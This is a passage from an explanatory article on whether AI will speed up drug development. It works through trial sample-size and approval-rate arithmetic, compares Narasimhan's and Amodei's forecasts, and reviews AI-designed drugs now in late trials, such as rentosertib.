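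$$n = 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

patients in each group. Imagine that untreated Parkinson's patients worsen by 6 points a year on a movement scale, with a standard deviation of 10. A drug that slows the disease by a quarter makes a difference of 1.5 points, so the trial needs about 710 patients in each group. A drug that stops the disease completely makes a difference of 6 points and needs about 45.

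A real cure would therefore be much easier to recognise than a weak drug. But the researchers would still have to wait a year for the 6 points to appear, and 45 patients are too few to reveal a side effect that kills one in a thousand. They would also first have to find the cure, which means choosing the right target. Alex Devereson of McKinsey says that safety problems from drugs acting on things other than their target cause around a quarter of failures in middle and late trials, and that current AI models struggle to predict these problems.

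Vas Narasimhan has given a forecast that is easier to check. He is chief executive of Novartis, which works with Isomorphic, and also sits on Anthropic's board. He thinks that within a decade AI could cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to about eight. He also hopes it could raise the approval rate for drugs entering human trials from 8% to 12%.

Of every 100 candidates entering trials, 12 would then reach patients instead of eight, and 88 would still fail. If a company started the same number of candidates each year, faster development would bring each success four years sooner but wouldn't increase the number of successes. If it kept the same number of projects running at once and finished each in two thirds of the time, it could test 150 candidates in the time it now takes to test 100. At a 12% success rate, 18 of those would be approved, more than twice today's eight.

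The gain is less dramatic for a single disease. With ten Parkinson's candidates that succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one approval would rise from 57% to 72%. If all ten aimed at the same wrong target, the chance would be close to zero at either success rate. Even an approved drug might only ease symptoms, as levodopa does.

Narasimhan's hopes are hard to reconcile with Amodei's dates. If development takes eight years, work on a drug that reaches patients in 2036 has to start by 2028. At the current 12 years, it would have had to start by 2024. For most diseases to have a cure by 2036, AI would have to find the right targets almost immediately or shorten development far more than Narasimhan expects.

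Amodei's forecast is also hard to score because he doesn't specify in the post what counts as a cure, or whether "most" means most diseases or most patients. A weakness of Narasimhan's figures is that drugmakers could raise the approval rate to 12% by making more drugs for well-understood targets, without helping anyone whose disease has no treatment.

### AI-designed drugs in late trials

By November 2026, only a few companies built around AI, such as Insilico Medicine and Generate Biomedicines, had drugs in late-stage trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration had approved none of those drugs. Isomorphic had just raised $5 billion at a reported value of $50 billion but had not yet tested a drug in a person. In January, Hassabis had expected its first human trials to begin by the end of the year, but with weeks left, the company said only that it was preparing for them.

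The first approval may go to a drug that many people wouldn't call AI-designed. Takeda is awaiting a decision on a psoriasis pill that came from software made by the company Schrödinger, which combines machine learning with simulations of how molecules interact. Schrödinger's chief executive says the public heard little about it because the company wasn't calling it AI. Psoriasis also suited this approach because an earlier drug had already shown that the target was right, and doctors can see within months whether a patient's skin has cleared.

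Insilico's lung drug rentosertib is a harder test, because AI helped to choose the target as well as design the molecule. A trial published in 2025 tested the drug for 12 weeks in 71 people with a disease that scars the lungs. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost an average of 20. Each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. Lung capacity is also a surrogate, so a larger and longer trial is needed to show whether patients on the drug live longer.
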